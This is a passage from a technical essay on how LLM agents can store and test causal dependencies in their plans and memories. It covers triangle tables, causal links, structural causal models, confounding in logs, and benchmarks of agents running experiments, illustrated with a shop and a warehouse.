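| Before the helper | helper free* | | 100 units in stock*; empty crates | customers in the shop* | |
| Goal | | | empty crates | | sales* |

The advert's full record now consists of its row and column. The row shows that the slot was free from the start and that the stock comes from the delivery. The column shows that the advert brings in customers, whom the helper needs. The empty crates get no asterisk because they are a side effect that no later step uses.

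PLANEX checks whether the plan can continue from a given step by looking at that step's row and the rows below it, in the columns to the left of the step. Fikes and colleagues call this block a kernel. If every fact marked with an asterisk in the kernel is true, the rest of the plan can go ahead. The advert's kernel contains the free slot, the 100 units and the free helper. PLANEX tests the kernels from the bottom row upwards, so it resumes as close to the goal as it can.

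Suppose a neighboring shop closes and gives the agent 100 units before the agent has ordered anything. The advert's kernel is already true, so the agent can skip the order. If the delivery is late, the advert's kernel is false but the delivery's kernel is true, so the agent should wait for the goods before advertising. If the supplier cancels and keeps the money, no kernel is true and the agent needs a new plan. But the table has no due dates, so the agent can't tell from it that a slot on day 6 will be gone by day 9.

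Fikes and colleagues illustrate the same flexibility with a robot that plans to push a box to a window, climb on it and close the window. On the way, the robot finds another box already under the window. PLANEX detects that this box can serve instead and continues with the rest of the plan. The scenario was hypothetical because their robot couldn't close windows, but PLANEX did control the actual robot.

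Knowing the reasons for each step also lets the robot reuse a plan. Fikes and colleagues replace the specific rooms and boxes in a plan with variables, then rework the proof of each step's preconditions to see which details must stay. A plan to fetch a box from the next room becomes a plan to push a box from its room into any adjacent one. But if the pushing action works only from room R2, the plan must keep R2. By the same reasoning, the shop could replace its supplier with any other that delivers in time.

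A recent blog post with the same title as the 1972 paper, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, explains the kernels through goal regression, which works backwards from a goal. If an action deletes nothing in the goal $g$, then what must be true before the action is

$$\mathrm{regr}(g, a) = (g \setminus \mathrm{add}(a)) \cup \mathrm{pre}(a).$$

Going back from "sales" through the helper gives the conditions of a free helper, 100 units in stock and customers in the shop. Going back through the advert then replaces the customers with a free advert slot, and the resulting conditions are the advert's kernel. MOOSE, the planner in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (2025), uses this method, called goal regression, to learn reusable rules from solved problems. It significantly advanced the state of the art in classical, numeric and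 optimal planning.

An agent that has the STRIPS rules and the plan can compute the kernels whenever it needs them. Storing the table avoids recomputing them, but the table grows with the square of the plan's length. A 200-step plan has 20,301 cells, most of them probably empty, and inserting a step near the start can change many of the rows below it.

### Causal links and threats

A more compact format keeps only the facts with asterisks. A causal link is a triple of the step that produces a condition, the condition itself, and the step that uses it. The advert's full record consists of three links:

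$$\text{start} \xrightarrow{\ \text{advert slot free}\ } \text{advert}$$

$$\text{delivery} \xrightarrow{\ \text{100 units in stock}\ } \text{advert}$$

$$\text{advert} \xrightarrow{\ \text{customers in the shop}\ } \text{helper}$$

The whole plan has eight links, one for each asterisk in the triangle table. The idea comes from Austin Tate's planner NONLIN, and McAllester and Rosenblitt's *Systematic Nonlinear Planning* (1991) turned it into a simple algorithm that never examines the same partial plan twice. These planners use a partial order, meaning they leave two steps unordered unless there is a reason to put one before the other.

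Links also let an agent detect interference from steps that seem unrelated. A step threatens a link if it could happen between the producer and the consumer and would make the condition false. Suppose a café offers to buy all 100 units on the evening of day 5. The sale threatens the delivery's links to both the advert and the helper.

A planner normally deals with a threat by moving the threatening step before the producer or after the consumer. The café sale can't come before the delivery, because there would be nothing to sell, and if it comes after the helper has served the customers, the goods may be gone. The agent should therefore turn the café down or order more. Changing the price makes none of the linked conditions false, so the agent has no reason to reconsider the price when the delivery is late.

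The links also show which steps are at risk when a condition fails. If the 100 units are missing, both the advert and the helper lose a condition they depend on. Without the advert there are no extra customers, so the helper loses a second condition. A step may still succeed if something else can supply the missing condition, so the agent has to check for alternatives.

One step in a plan may come before another because it produces something the other needs, because it has to use a fact before the other deletes it, or because it deletes a fact that the other must then restore. *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024) records which of these reasons apply to an ordering, and the fact concerned, using three labels that Siddiqui and Haslum introduced in 2012. *Planning by Rewriting* (2011) uses a similar distinction to find steps that are ordered only to avoid a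 threat, which a planner may therefore be able to swap.

In the shop, "serve the customers before selling to the café" is an ordering of this protective kind. If the agent doubles its stock order, it can drop that constraint, but the advert still needs stock. *A Domain-Independent Algorithm for Plan Adaptation* stores the purpose of every step, link and constraint in a plan, and notes that a planner needs these reasons to adapt a plan, though not to make one. An LLM agent on a long task is nearly always adapting an earlier plan, so it has more use for these reasons than a program that plans once and stops.

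### What would have happened otherwise

After the supplier's delay, the agent may need to work out whether the advert was a bad idea or just unlucky. A causal link shows that the advert needed stock, but not how many sales it would have brought in if the stock had arrived on time.

A structural causal model, the format associated with computer scientist Judea Pearl, can be used to answer this. It has an equation for each quantity, giving its value in terms of its direct causes. Background variables, written $U$ here, represent everything the model doesn't explain. In the causal graph, arrows run from the quantities on the right of each equation to the one on the left. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, such a model predicts the effects of interventions and determines whether claims about what would have happened are true, or how probable they are.

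A small model of the shop might look like this, with invented numbers:

$$
\begin{aligned}
D &= 5 + U_D && \text{(delivery day)}\\
S &= 100 \cdot O \ \text{ if } D \le 6, \text{ otherwise } 0 && \text{(stock on day 6)}\\
A &= O && \text{(advert)}\\
H &= A && \text{(helper)}\\
C &= 10 + U_C \cdot A && \text{(customers)}\\
Y &= \min(S,\ C,\ 30 + 50H) && \text{(sales)}
\end{aligned}
$$

$O$ is 1 if the agent orders and 0 if it doesn't. Ten customers come without the advert, and the advert brings in $U_C$ more. The shop can serve 30 people without a helper and 80 with one. The advert's full record consists of its own equation and the equations in which $A$ appears. Working out the advert's effect on sales also requires the equation for $Y$ and the equations for the other quantities in that equation.

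An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. In the agent's log, every advert appears with an order, so adverts predict full shelves. But if someone sets $A = 1$ while $O = 0$, the stock stays at zero, because only the equation for the advert has changed. An agent that relied on the correlation in its log would wrongly predict full shelves.

Answering a question about what would have happened also requires taking the actual events into account. 1Cademy's *Evaluating Counterfactuals in Structural Causal Models* gives three steps for doing this. Suppose the goods come on day 9, and 70 customers arrive on day 6 and leave with nothing.

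1. **Work out the background from what happened.** The delivery was four days late, so $U_D = 4$. Seventy customers came, so $U_C = 60$.
2. **Change the thing in question.** To ask about a punctual delivery, replace the first equation with $D = 5$.
3. **Recalculate.** The shop has 100 units, 70 customers and room to serve 80, so it sells 70 units.

In general, if $M_x$ is the model after setting $X = x$, and $u$ stands for the background values, the answer is $Y_x(u) = Y_{M_x}(u)$.

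The agent can now judge the advert. Because the delivery was late, canceling the advert would have left sales at zero and saved only its cost and the helper's wage. If the delivery had been on time, canceling it would have cut sales from 70 to 10. The advert was therefore a good decision that failed because the supplier delivered late. If the agent had kept the advert but not hired the helper, an on-time delivery would have led to 30 sales.

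An agent can also answer some of these questions with STRIPS rules. If the rules are complete and nothing is random, it can remove a step and replay the plan. The structural model adds quantities and background values, so the agent can keep what it learned about the 70 customers while changing the delivery date.

This makes it the record that takes the most work to write. Someone has to supply the equations, and observations almost never determine the effects of interventions without further assumptions. Stock on day 6 and stock on day 7 are separate quantities, so a model of a long task needs many variables or a rule for generating them. The equation $A = O$ records that the agent advertises whenever it orders, but not the purpose of the advert, which a causal link makes easier to see.

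### Arrows without conditions

Many current LLM agents store a graph, but its arrows often hold much less information than a causal link does. In their survey *Graph-based Agent Memory*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) define such a memory as a network of events, entities, concepts or observations, joined by semantic, temporal, causal or logical relations. They point out that an ordinary log also fits this definition, as a chain, and so does a similarity-retrieval store, as a graph in which every pair of entries is connected with a weight equal to their similarity. The definition is useful for comparing systems, but it is so broad that knowing a memory is a graph gives a developer almost no information about which of the four questions an agent can answer with it.

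*Graph-Augmented Large Language Model Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes several designs, including A-Mem and AriGraph. A-Mem writes a note with keywords and tags for each new memory and links it to related notes. The advert's note might be "Advert booked for day 6", tagged "marketing" and "stock", with links to the notes on the order and the price. AriGraph stores triples, each made up of two objects and the relation between them, and links each triple to the observation it came from. The advert's triple might be "shop, advertises, goods", linked to the entry for the day of the booking. An agent could use either record to find the advert, but not to decide whether it should still run.

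Task and tool graphs are closer to planning formats. Their arrows usually mean that the output of one task or tool fits the input of another. Like a STRIPS rule, this condition describes which tools could work together in general, but it doesn't show which result a particular decision relied on.

Other systems store causal relations separately, as MAGMA does in a graph of their own. But an agent can't check an arrow labeled "causes" unless the arrow includes a condition. Suppose the shop's memory contains only an arrow from the delivery to the advert. If the delivery is late but a neighbor supplies 100 units, the agent may cancel an advert that would have worked. If the delivery arrives on time with 90 units broken, the agent may run the advert when it shouldn't. The café's offer has no arrow to the advert, so the agent can't find that threat by following arrows. If two suppliers each have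 an arrow to the advert, the agent can't tell whether the advert needs both deliveries or just one.

A free-text label can include the missing condition, such as "the advert needs the delivered goods on the shelf by day 6". A capable model can use that sentence well, as an agent did with Letta's note about Rebecca's lunch. But the software can't compare the sentence directly with the stock count, so the model has to interpret it again each time.

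A system described as storing dependencies may not attach conditions to its arrows. *ActiveMem* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its memory tree as preserving causal chains, but each node contains only a list of numbers summarizing past states, a pointer to its parent and pointers to its children. To retrieve a path, the software moves down the tree, choosing the child most similar to the current state at each level. When it removes a node that has not proved useful, it attaches that node's children to the node above. If it removed the delivery from a chain running from the order through the delivery to the advert, an arrow would run straight from the order to the advert, as if placing the order were enough.

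ActiveMem nonetheless scored 73 percent on the household tasks of ALFWorld with SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, compared with 64 percent for MemGen, the best rival method. A memory can evidently help an agent without recording conditions. But Wu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the part of ActiveMem that manages the tree, so we can't tell from these scores how much the tree's structure helped or what recording explicit conditions would add.

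### Which format to use

For an agent like the one running the shop, causal links are the best starting point. The agent can write a link in one line when it makes a decision, while the reason is still in its prompt. Ordinary software can later test the link's condition if it refers to something measurable, such as the stock count. STRIPS rules are worth adding for recurring actions, and structural equations for a few quantities, such as spending on adverts, where the agent must know how much difference a decision makes. These recommendations are based on what an agent can compute from each format, because none of the experiments described so far compares the formats within the same agent.

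| Form | What must hold before? | What did it achieve, and for which step? | What breaks if a fact fails? | What would have happened otherwise? | Cost of writing | Cost of upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow without a condition | No | Names the steps, but not what passes between them | Gives candidates only | No | Very low | Low, but outdated arrows are hard to spot |
| STRIPS rule | Yes | Gives effects, but not the step that needs them | Only after a search through the plan | By replay, if the rules are complete and nothing is random | One rule for each kind of action | Low while the world's rules stay the same |
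| Triangle table | Yes, with the source of each condition | Yes | Yes, for the rest of the plan | Only with the STRIPS rules | Computed from the rules and the plan | High if the plan often changes |
| Causal links | Yes, with the source of each condition | Yes | Yes, and new steps that threaten a condition | No | One link for each precondition | A check of each new step against the existing links |
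| Structural equations | Only as far as the equations include it | Gives the size of effects, but not their purpose | Yes, and by how much | Yes | High: variables, equations and background values | High: new variables and revised equations as the task goes on |

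## Finding the dependencies in an agent's experience

An agent can record its reasons as it makes each decision, so it doesn't have to discover every dependency. But those reasons rely on general beliefs, such as that adverts bring in customers and that goods in transit arrive. If a belief is wrong, any dependency based on it is wrong too, however carefully the agent recorded it.

An agent has three sources for its beliefs about dependencies. The easiest to use is the documentation for its tools. Having a model read the logs of past attempts is harder, since logs are long and easy to misread. Deliberate experiments are the hardest, because the agent has to change something in its environment and accept the consequences.

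### Reading the documentation

A tool's signature lists its inputs and outputs. If an ordering tool returns an order number and a tracking tool needs one, tracking probably depends on ordering. *GOAT* (2025), a method for training agents to use tools, builds a graph of these dependencies, in which each arrow is labeled with the input that the earlier tool's output can fill. Checking every pair of tools would take too many real calls, so GOAT starts with far too many arrows, removes the clearly incompatible ones with quick filters, and tests only the rest with real calls. To test an arrow, a language model writes inputs for the earlier tool, runs it, and checks whether the output fits the later one.

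Real documentation is often too messy for this to work well. *In-N-Out* (2025) is a set of tool graphs that experts annotated by hand. Models not trained on the task did poorly at producing such graphs from documentation.

Matching outputs to inputs also misses some preconditions. *HyperAgent* (2026) gives the example of a login tool, which opens a session that a protected tool requires. The protected tool may not take any of the login tool's output as input, so a graph of inputs and outputs would have no arrow between them. HyperAgent uses GPT-4o to look for such conditions and effects in the tool descriptions. The shop's advert has the same problem, because a booking tool would take a date and some text, and its signature would include nothing about stock.

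*Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) uses logs as well as documentation. For each tool, a model writes a "contract" that lists what the tool requires, what it produces and how risky it is, much like a STRIPS rule with a risk label. Comparing the state before and after a successful call reveals the tool's effects, and a failed call can point to a missing precondition. Software then uses the contracts to show the agent only the tools it needs next.

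With contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 had inferred, agents completed 98.0 percent of 102 tasks, one task fewer than with handwritten contracts. They used 2,528 tokens on average, compared with 26,172 when they saw all 100 tools. This is a good result, but the setting was favorable because the tools were synthetic and the model received a fixed list of state variables in which to express every condition. An agent in an unfamiliar environment would first have to work out which variables matter. The logs also came mainly from correct solutions, so they contained few of the failures that reveal preconditions.

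An agent can use its experience to improve poor tool documentation. In *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), agents rewrite tool descriptions after observing what their calls do. They perform better this way than with existing approaches, and use fewer tokens.

### Reading past attempts

An early system that stored causal statements from experience is CLIN, which Majumder, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *CLIN*, tested in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school-science tasks such as boiling a liquid or growing a plant. CLIN attempts a task several times. After each attempt, it gives GPT-4 the log, the final score and the memories from the last three attempts, and asks for a new list of statements in two forms:

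- one action is necessary for another;
- one action does not contribute to another.

Each statement also shows how certain it is, with "may" for a tentative claim and "should" for a more confident one. GPT-4 rewrites the list after every attempt, so a claim can become firmer, change or disappear, while the model itself stays the same.

In one environment the stove was broken but a lighter was available. CLIN recorded that using the lighter on the pot should be necessary to heat the water, and that turning on a broken stove does not contribute to boiling. To prepare for new environments, it condenses the memories from its best attempts into broader statements, for example about heat sources and containers.

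Majumder and colleagues compared CLIN with Reflexion, an agent that writes itself free-form advice after a failure. Both agents used GPT-4, and their scores, out of 100, are averages over 18 tasks.

| Agent and setting | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reflexion | 39.4 |
| CLIN, first attempt with an empty memory | 48.6 |
| CLIN, after up to five attempts in the same environment | 62.2 |
| CLIN, first attempt in a new environment, with general memories | 52.7 |
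| CLIN, after further attempts in that new environment | 69.5 |

CLIN outscored Reflexion by 23 points in the same environment, but it already led by nine points before its memory contained anything. That early lead came largely from a separate module that states a goal before each action, since removing that module lowered the score by 18 points. To test the causal format, Majumder and colleagues let GPT-4 write free-form advice instead, and the average score fell by six points. That drop is the best measure of how much the format itself helped a 2023 model.

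A bigger problem is that a single success can't establish that something is "necessary". A successful log shows that the lighter heated the water, but not that the water would have stayed cold without it, and in a kitchen with a working oven the lighter would not be necessary. CLIN sometimes gets the missing comparison by accident when it repeats a task, but it does not plan its attempts for that purpose. It also learns nothing about things it never tries. When the task was to make orange paint and CLIN started outdoors, it did not know about the art studio where the red and yellow paints were, so it tried unrelated objects, including an orange.

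Later systems mostly still ask a model to find the causes, as CLIN does, but store them differently. AMA-Agent, for example, has a model extract the links for its graph from the log. Luo and colleagues cite CLIN and REMI, a lifestyle assistant, as examples of memories that build causal dependencies. REMI's memory (Raman, R and Ragav, 2025) is a graph of a user's habits in which each arrow has a weight, such as 0.8 for the arrow from a late bedtime to fatigue the next day. If a chain has a gap, the model may fill it with a plausible guess.

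REMI scored between 0.4 and 0.8 on "causal reasoning accuracy" in 28 scenarios with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while an agent that only retrieved memories scored zero. But this measure is the share of a system's proposed causes that resemble its answer in wording, so a false cause counts as much as a true one. In one scenario where it scored 0.6, REMI listed "coffee sometimes helps, but not always" as a cause of feeling foggy at 2 p.m.

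### Why order does not prove cause

A log shows the sequence of events, which a model can easily mistake for cause and effect. Suppose a warehouse agent sometimes sends staff a reminder about an order, and the log contains 200 orders.

| | Reminder sent | Shipped the same day | No reminder | Shipped the same day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 priority orders | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| 100 ordinary orders | 20 | 6 (30%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
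| All orders | 100 | 78 (78%) | 100 | 42 (42%) |

The reminders had no effect on whether orders shipped on time. Within each kind of order, the on-time rate was the same with or without a reminder, even though every reminder came before the shipment and orders with a reminder shipped on time far more often overall.

The 36-point difference comes entirely from the mix of orders. Four fifths of the orders with reminders were priority orders, compared with one fifth of those without. Priority is a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome, because it leads the agent to send a reminder and the staff to ship quickly.

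To estimate what the reminder does, compare orders of the same kind and then average the results using the mix in the whole log. If $R$ is the reminder, $Y$ is same-day shipping and $Z$ is the kind of order, then

$$P(Y \mid do(R=r)) = \sum_{z} P(Y \mid R=r, Z=z)\,P(Z=z).$$

The term $do(R=r)$ stands for an intervention on the reminder, whatever the kind of order. Half of all orders are priority orders, so the rate with a reminder is

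$$0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.60,$$

and the calculation without a reminder is identical. The adjusted rate is 60 percent either way. The pooled figure of 78 percent used weights of 0.8 and 0.2 instead, because that was the mix among orders with reminders.

This adjustment works only if the log records the kind of order and there is no other confounder. Each kind must also include some orders with a reminder and some without. If the agent had reminded staff about every priority order and no others, there would be nothing to compare within either kind. The variable being adjusted for must also not be a consequence of the action. If reminders worked by moving an order up the queue, comparing only orders at the same place in the queue would hide their effect.

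This kind of error is especially likely when reading agents' logs, because agents choose their actions to suit the circumstances. A good agent sends reminders when speed matters, advertises when stock is coming and retries when something looks wrong. The more sensibly it acts, the more closely its actions follow the circumstances, and the harder it is to tell from the log which of the two caused an outcome.

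An experiment avoids the problem. If the agent assigns each order to a group by coin flip, both groups will have about the same share of priority orders, and about 60 percent of the orders in each group will ship the same day. The agent doesn't need to know that priority matters, or even that it exists.

### The error that watching cannot remove

Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, calculate how much confounding hurts an agent that plans with a world model, which predicts what the environment will do after an action. They consider agents that work across connected modules, such as payment, inventory and shipping. A log in which payment always comes before shipping does not show whether payment authorizes shipping, whether inventory lies between them, or whether something hidden triggers both.

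Let $Z$ be everything the agent can see, including its own action, and let $Y$ be the outcome. The average outcome in the log for a given $Z$ is $\mu^{\text{obs}}(Z)$, and the average when the agent sets the action deliberately is $\mu^{\text{int}}(Z)$. With enough data, a predictor fitted to the log settles on $\mu^{\text{obs}}$. Its expected squared error when the agent intervenes is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{int}}\big[(Y-\mu^{\text{int}}(Z))^2\big] + \delta^2, \qquad \delta^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{int}}\big[(\mu^{\text{int}}(Z)-\mu^{\text{obs}}(Z))^2\big].$$

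The first term is randomness that no predictor could remove, and $\delta^2$ is the error added by learning from observation. The proof splits the error into $Y-\mu^{\text{int}}$ and $\mu^{\text{int}}-\mu^{\text{obs}}$ and squares the sum. The cross term disappears because $Y-\mu^{\text{int}}$ averages to zero for any given $Z$.

Suppose the warehouse log didn't record which orders were priority. A predictor fitted to it would give a 78 percent chance of same-day shipping after a reminder and 42 percent without one, but the true chance is 60 percent whether one deliberately sends a reminder or withholds it. The predictor is off by 0.18 in both cases, which adds $\delta^2 = 0.0324$ to the unavoidable variance of 0.24. Logging another million orders in the same way would not reduce that error.

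The error can also build up along a chain of modules. Song and Cai assume that the predictor has at least a 6 percent chance of making a mistake at each link. Over nine links, the chance of at least one mistake is then at least $1 - 0.94^9$, or about 43 percent.

Their remedy, a framework called FedCausalCompose, looks for events in one module that might affect another and tests whether interventions in the first cause responses in the second. It then uses the links that pass this test to join the modules' separate models. In the full design, each module would share only summaries of its interventions and the responses, so that companies could keep their logs private. Song and Cai, however, tested a version with all the logs in one place.

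How many interventions does this take? Let $q$ be the chance that an agent intervenes in the first module in a given round, and $r$ the chance that someone observes the response in the second. After $N$ independent rounds, the chance of never having seen the two together is $(1-qr)^N$, which is at most $e^{-Nqr}$. To find all $|E|$ true arrows with probability at least $1-\alpha$, it is enough to have

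$$N \ge \frac{\log(|E|/\alpha)}{qr}.$$

With 14 true arrows and a 5 percent risk of missing any, this comes to 12 rounds if $qr = 0.48$ and 42 rounds if $qr = 0.135$. (Song and Cai state the requirement in matched tests, but they prove it for rounds.) The bound covers only missed arrows and assumes one matched test is enough to confirm an arrow. In a noisy environment, one order that ships promptly after a reminder does not confirm that the reminder caused it, so keeping out false arrows takes many more tests.

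In simulations, arrow recovery depended heavily on how often the agent intervened. Song and Cai measured it with an F1 score, which is 1 only if the agent finds every true arrow and adds no false ones. The score was 0 without interventions, 0.19 at an intervention rate of 10 percent, 0.71 at 25 percent and 0.79 at 100 percent. Intervening 25 percent of the time gave most of the benefit, which is encouraging for agents that can't experiment all the time.

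Even a complete set of arrows doesn't guarantee better predictions. Song and Cai prove that the causal model predicts better if $\delta^2$ exceeds a limit that grows with the errors in each module's model and in how the modules fit together. With six modules, the limit is 36 times the worst module's error plus six times the error in how the modules fit together. The guarantee doesn't apply if confounding is weak and the modules' models are inaccurate. The causal model's advantage also shrinks when the agent's action reveals the hidden cause. If the agent worded its reminders differently for priority orders, a predictor could infer priority from the wording.

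### What happened when agents received the arrows

Song and Cai then gave agents prompts based on the plain log alone, the log with the arrows their method had discovered, or the log with the true arrows.

Song and Cai's clearest positive result comes from API-Bank, a test of structured tool use in which tasks follow steps such as logging in, looking something up, changing it and verifying the change. Success rose from 3.61 percent with the plain log to 4.64 percent with discovered arrows and 5.67 percent with true ones. If they divided the 582 evaluations equally, the agents solved 7, 9 and 11 tasks out of 194. Their theory predicts this order, but a difference of four tasks could easily be chance.

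In the retail part of τ-bench, where agents handle customer-service conversations, prompts with arrows did worse than the plain log. After Song and Cai added a short instruction to stay focused on the customer's main goal, the prompts with arrows improved and did better than the plain log. They conclude that the agents had been ignoring the arrows, and that a prompt must make clear how an arrow relates to the decision.

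The household tasks of ALFWorld provide a more direct check. Song and Cai varied the share of correct arrows in the prompt from none to all across five levels, and the success rates were 30, 45, 20, 35 and 40 percent, respectively. An agent that relied on the list should have done badly when every arrow was wrong, but this one did about as well as before, so it was probably ignoring most of the list.

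Song and Cai therefore argue that causal structure helps most when it matches the form in which an agent chooses its actions, as it does with tools that have explicit inputs and preconditions. This is plausible and fits the case for attaching conditions to arrows. But Song and Cai drew the module boundaries and the true arrows themselves, and most of their agent tests were single runs, with margins of error of about 7 to 21 points. Their mathematics firmly establishes the disadvantage of learning only by watching, but their agent experiments are much weaker evidence that supplying arrows improves decisions.

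### How well agents experiment

Psychologists have long studied causal learning with the "blicket" test, in which a machine lights up when the right objects, called blickets, are placed on it. Any single blicket is enough under one rule, while the other requires several together. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which LLM agents reliably worked out the first rule but failed on the second. Sales in the shop follow the second kind of rule because they require both stock and customers, so an agent that tested each alone would conclude that neither mattered.

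*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) found that LLMs did not consistently benefit from choosing their own tests, even though such choice should help. It also found that the best human participants did better on the rules that needed several objects. One possible reason is confirmation bias, the habit of running tests expected to succeed. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies this bias in the same blicket task and tries a prompt that tells the model to think in opposites.

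Newer studies use larger systems and can show where an investigation goes wrong. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a budget for observations and experiments to find the direct causes of an outcome. Variables have random names, so the agent can't guess the causes from general knowledge. Thirteen models made 6,727 attempts. In the simpler of two settings, 94 percent of the errors that the researchers could trace came from designing the experiments, and the rest came from interpreting the results.

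A separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 supports this. The model found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when it received experiments that changed one variable and held all the others fixed, but in only 9 when the experiments let the other variables respond.

If the shop's agent cancels its order and sales fall, it may record an arrow from the order straight to sales, even though the order affects sales only through the stock. If the agent canceled the order but kept the shelf full with borrowed goods, it would see sales stay the same. Without such controls, its memory would fill up with arrows between steps that are only indirectly related.

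Agents can learn to run controlled experiments from a written procedure. Liu and colleagues gave a five-step procedure to three models that had never run a controlled experiment unprompted. With it, the models averaged 2.7 to 4.5 such experiments per task and found exactly the right causes in 87, 73 and 40 percent of tasks. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, needed no procedure and was right every time on a set of 15 systems.

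GPT-6 Astra still fails about half the time on harder problems. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) puts agents in charge of a failing system, such as a greenhouse or a data center, with about 25 controls and a limit of 15 experiments. The available data are confounded or selectively filtered, and the controls have realistic names that don't reliably indicate what they do. The table shows how far three models got in one run on 54 systems, as percentages.

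| Model | Tested a true cause on its own | Also tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a fix that works | Recommended a fix that works | Also explained the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |

The two GPT models nearly always tested a correct control but often failed to find the right dose or the second control the fix needed. Claude Opus 5.5 more often missed the correct control or moved it the wrong way. GPT-6 Astra repaired 61 percent of the systems in which two controls act mainly together, so the older weakness with combined causes is much smaller, at least in that model. When two independent causes each explained part of the problem, no model succeeded more than 6 percent of the time.

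A simple script repaired 51 percent of the systems, almost as many as the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 53 percent over three runs. The script ranked the controls by how strongly they correlated with the outcome, then tested the top ones. Correlations are poor evidence of cause, but they take little computation and help narrow down what to test. An agent that can run code could use such a script to choose its experiments and reserve its own reasoning for cases with several causes.

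Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when they can see the full history of their experiments. Normally, each agent saw only its latest result and its own notes from the previous turn. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra repaired the system and explained it correctly 56 percent of the time, up from 41 percent, while GPT-6.1 Sol's rate did not change. Results vary a lot between runs, but Astra's gain suggests that an agent should keep the original results of its experiments as well as the causal links it inferred from them.

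### What an agent cannot test

Many useful experiments are too harmful to run. The shop's agent could test whether its advert depends on having stock by running it with nothing to sell, but it would lose customers, and it can't take back an order it has already paid for. Babu and Iyer's risk labels suggest a sensible rule that the agent should experiment freely with tools that only read information, but ask permission before testing one that changes something outside the agent. The agent could also experiment on a copy of the system to learn how the ordering software behaves, though not how customers do.

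Even harmless experiments can take a long time. By the usual statistical standards, about 25 orders with a reminder and 25 without would be enough to test whether the warehouse log's 36-point difference is real. Detecting a rise from 60 to 70 percent would take about 350 of each. A warehouse may handle that many orders in a day, but a shop that places one advert a month will never place enough adverts for such a test. Experiments are therefore most useful for rules that apply often. For a link that matters only once, the agent has to rely on the documentation, its own reasons at the time and a capable model's background knowledge of adverts and stock.

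Liu and colleagues point out that a hidden cause does no harm if the agent can itself set the variable whose effect it is measuring, because doing so cuts the hidden cause's connection to that variable. The coin flip does this for reminders. But the agent can't set the weather, a competitor's prices or the supplier's reliability. For those it can only adjust for what the log contains, and a hidden cause will bias the answer.

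### How wrong arrows show themselves

A memory can contain many wrong causal arrows and still predict well. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent studies a set of artificial crystals and predicts the frequency of a new one. In systems with six variables, GPT-5.2-high predicted correctly 92 percent of the time from observations alone, but its arrows had an F1 score of only 0.47. When it could also intervene, it predicted correctly 80 percent of the time and its arrows had an F1 score of 0.80. An agent that judged its memory only by everyday predictions would have preferred the less accurate arrows.

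Some wrong arrows conflict with data the agent already has. Yang and colleagues found that failed runs typically ended with about half the allowed interventions unused and with a theory that did not fit the agent's own results. Making the agent check its theory against those results before answering raised accuracy from 48 to 60 percent in systems with four variables. The check requires no new experiments, so an agent could run it whenever it adds an arrow.

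A confounded arrow passes that check but fails later, when the agent changes its policy. Suppose the warehouse agent concludes that its reminders make orders ship the same day, and starts sending them for ordinary orders too. It would predict that about 16 of the next 20 ordinary orders will ship the same day, but only about six would. Just after a policy change is therefore a good time to compare predictions with results.

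An agent can also discover a missing precondition when an action fails even though every recorded condition holds. An unnecessary precondition is much harder to notice. If the shop's memory contains a false rule that adverts need a helper, the agent will never advertise without one, so no failure will expose the mistake. Babu and Iyer describe the same danger in tool contracts, where an overly strict contract hides a tool that the agent needs. To find such rules, the agent has to know which of its arrows it has never tested. It can record where each arrow came from (a manual, a model's reading of a log or an experiment) and occasionally act against an untested one when a failure would do little harm.

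## Keeping track of effects that have not yet arrived

An agent can know that orders lead to deliveries and still make bad decisions while waiting for one. Suppose the shop starts day 0 with 75 units and sells 15 a day. That morning it orders 100 more, which will arrive on the morning of day 5. The agent also has a standing instruction to order 100 units whenever it has fewer than 50 in stock.

| Morning | On the shelf | Still to come from the day-0 order | Total | Agent that looks only at the shelf | Agent that counts both |
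|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 60 | 100 | 160 | Waits | Waits |
| Day 2 | 45 | 100 | 145 | Orders 100 | Waits |
| Day 3 | 30 | 100 | 130 | Orders 100 | Waits |
| Day 4 | 15 | 100 | 115 | Orders 100 | Waits |
| Day 5 | 100 | 0 | 100 | Waits | Waits |

If the three extra orders also take five days, they arrive on days 7, 8 and 9. On the morning of day 9 the shop has 340 units, more than three weeks' sales, instead of 40.

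Counting pending goods prevents duplicate orders, but the threshold of 50 is still too low. The agent that counts both stock and pending goods places its next order on day 9, with 40 units left. It runs out during day 11, and the new goods don't arrive until day 14. Customers buy 75 units during the five-day delivery, so the agent has to reorder while it still has at least 75 on the shelf or on the way.

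### Adding recent actions to the observation

As with the two day-2 shops described earlier, the shelf alone doesn't show whether an order is on its way. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, has a standard repair for this. If every action takes effect exactly $d$ steps late, the state becomes the last observation plus the last $d$ actions:

$$x_t = (o_t,\ a_{t-d},\ a_{t-d+1},\ \dots,\ a_{t-1}).$$

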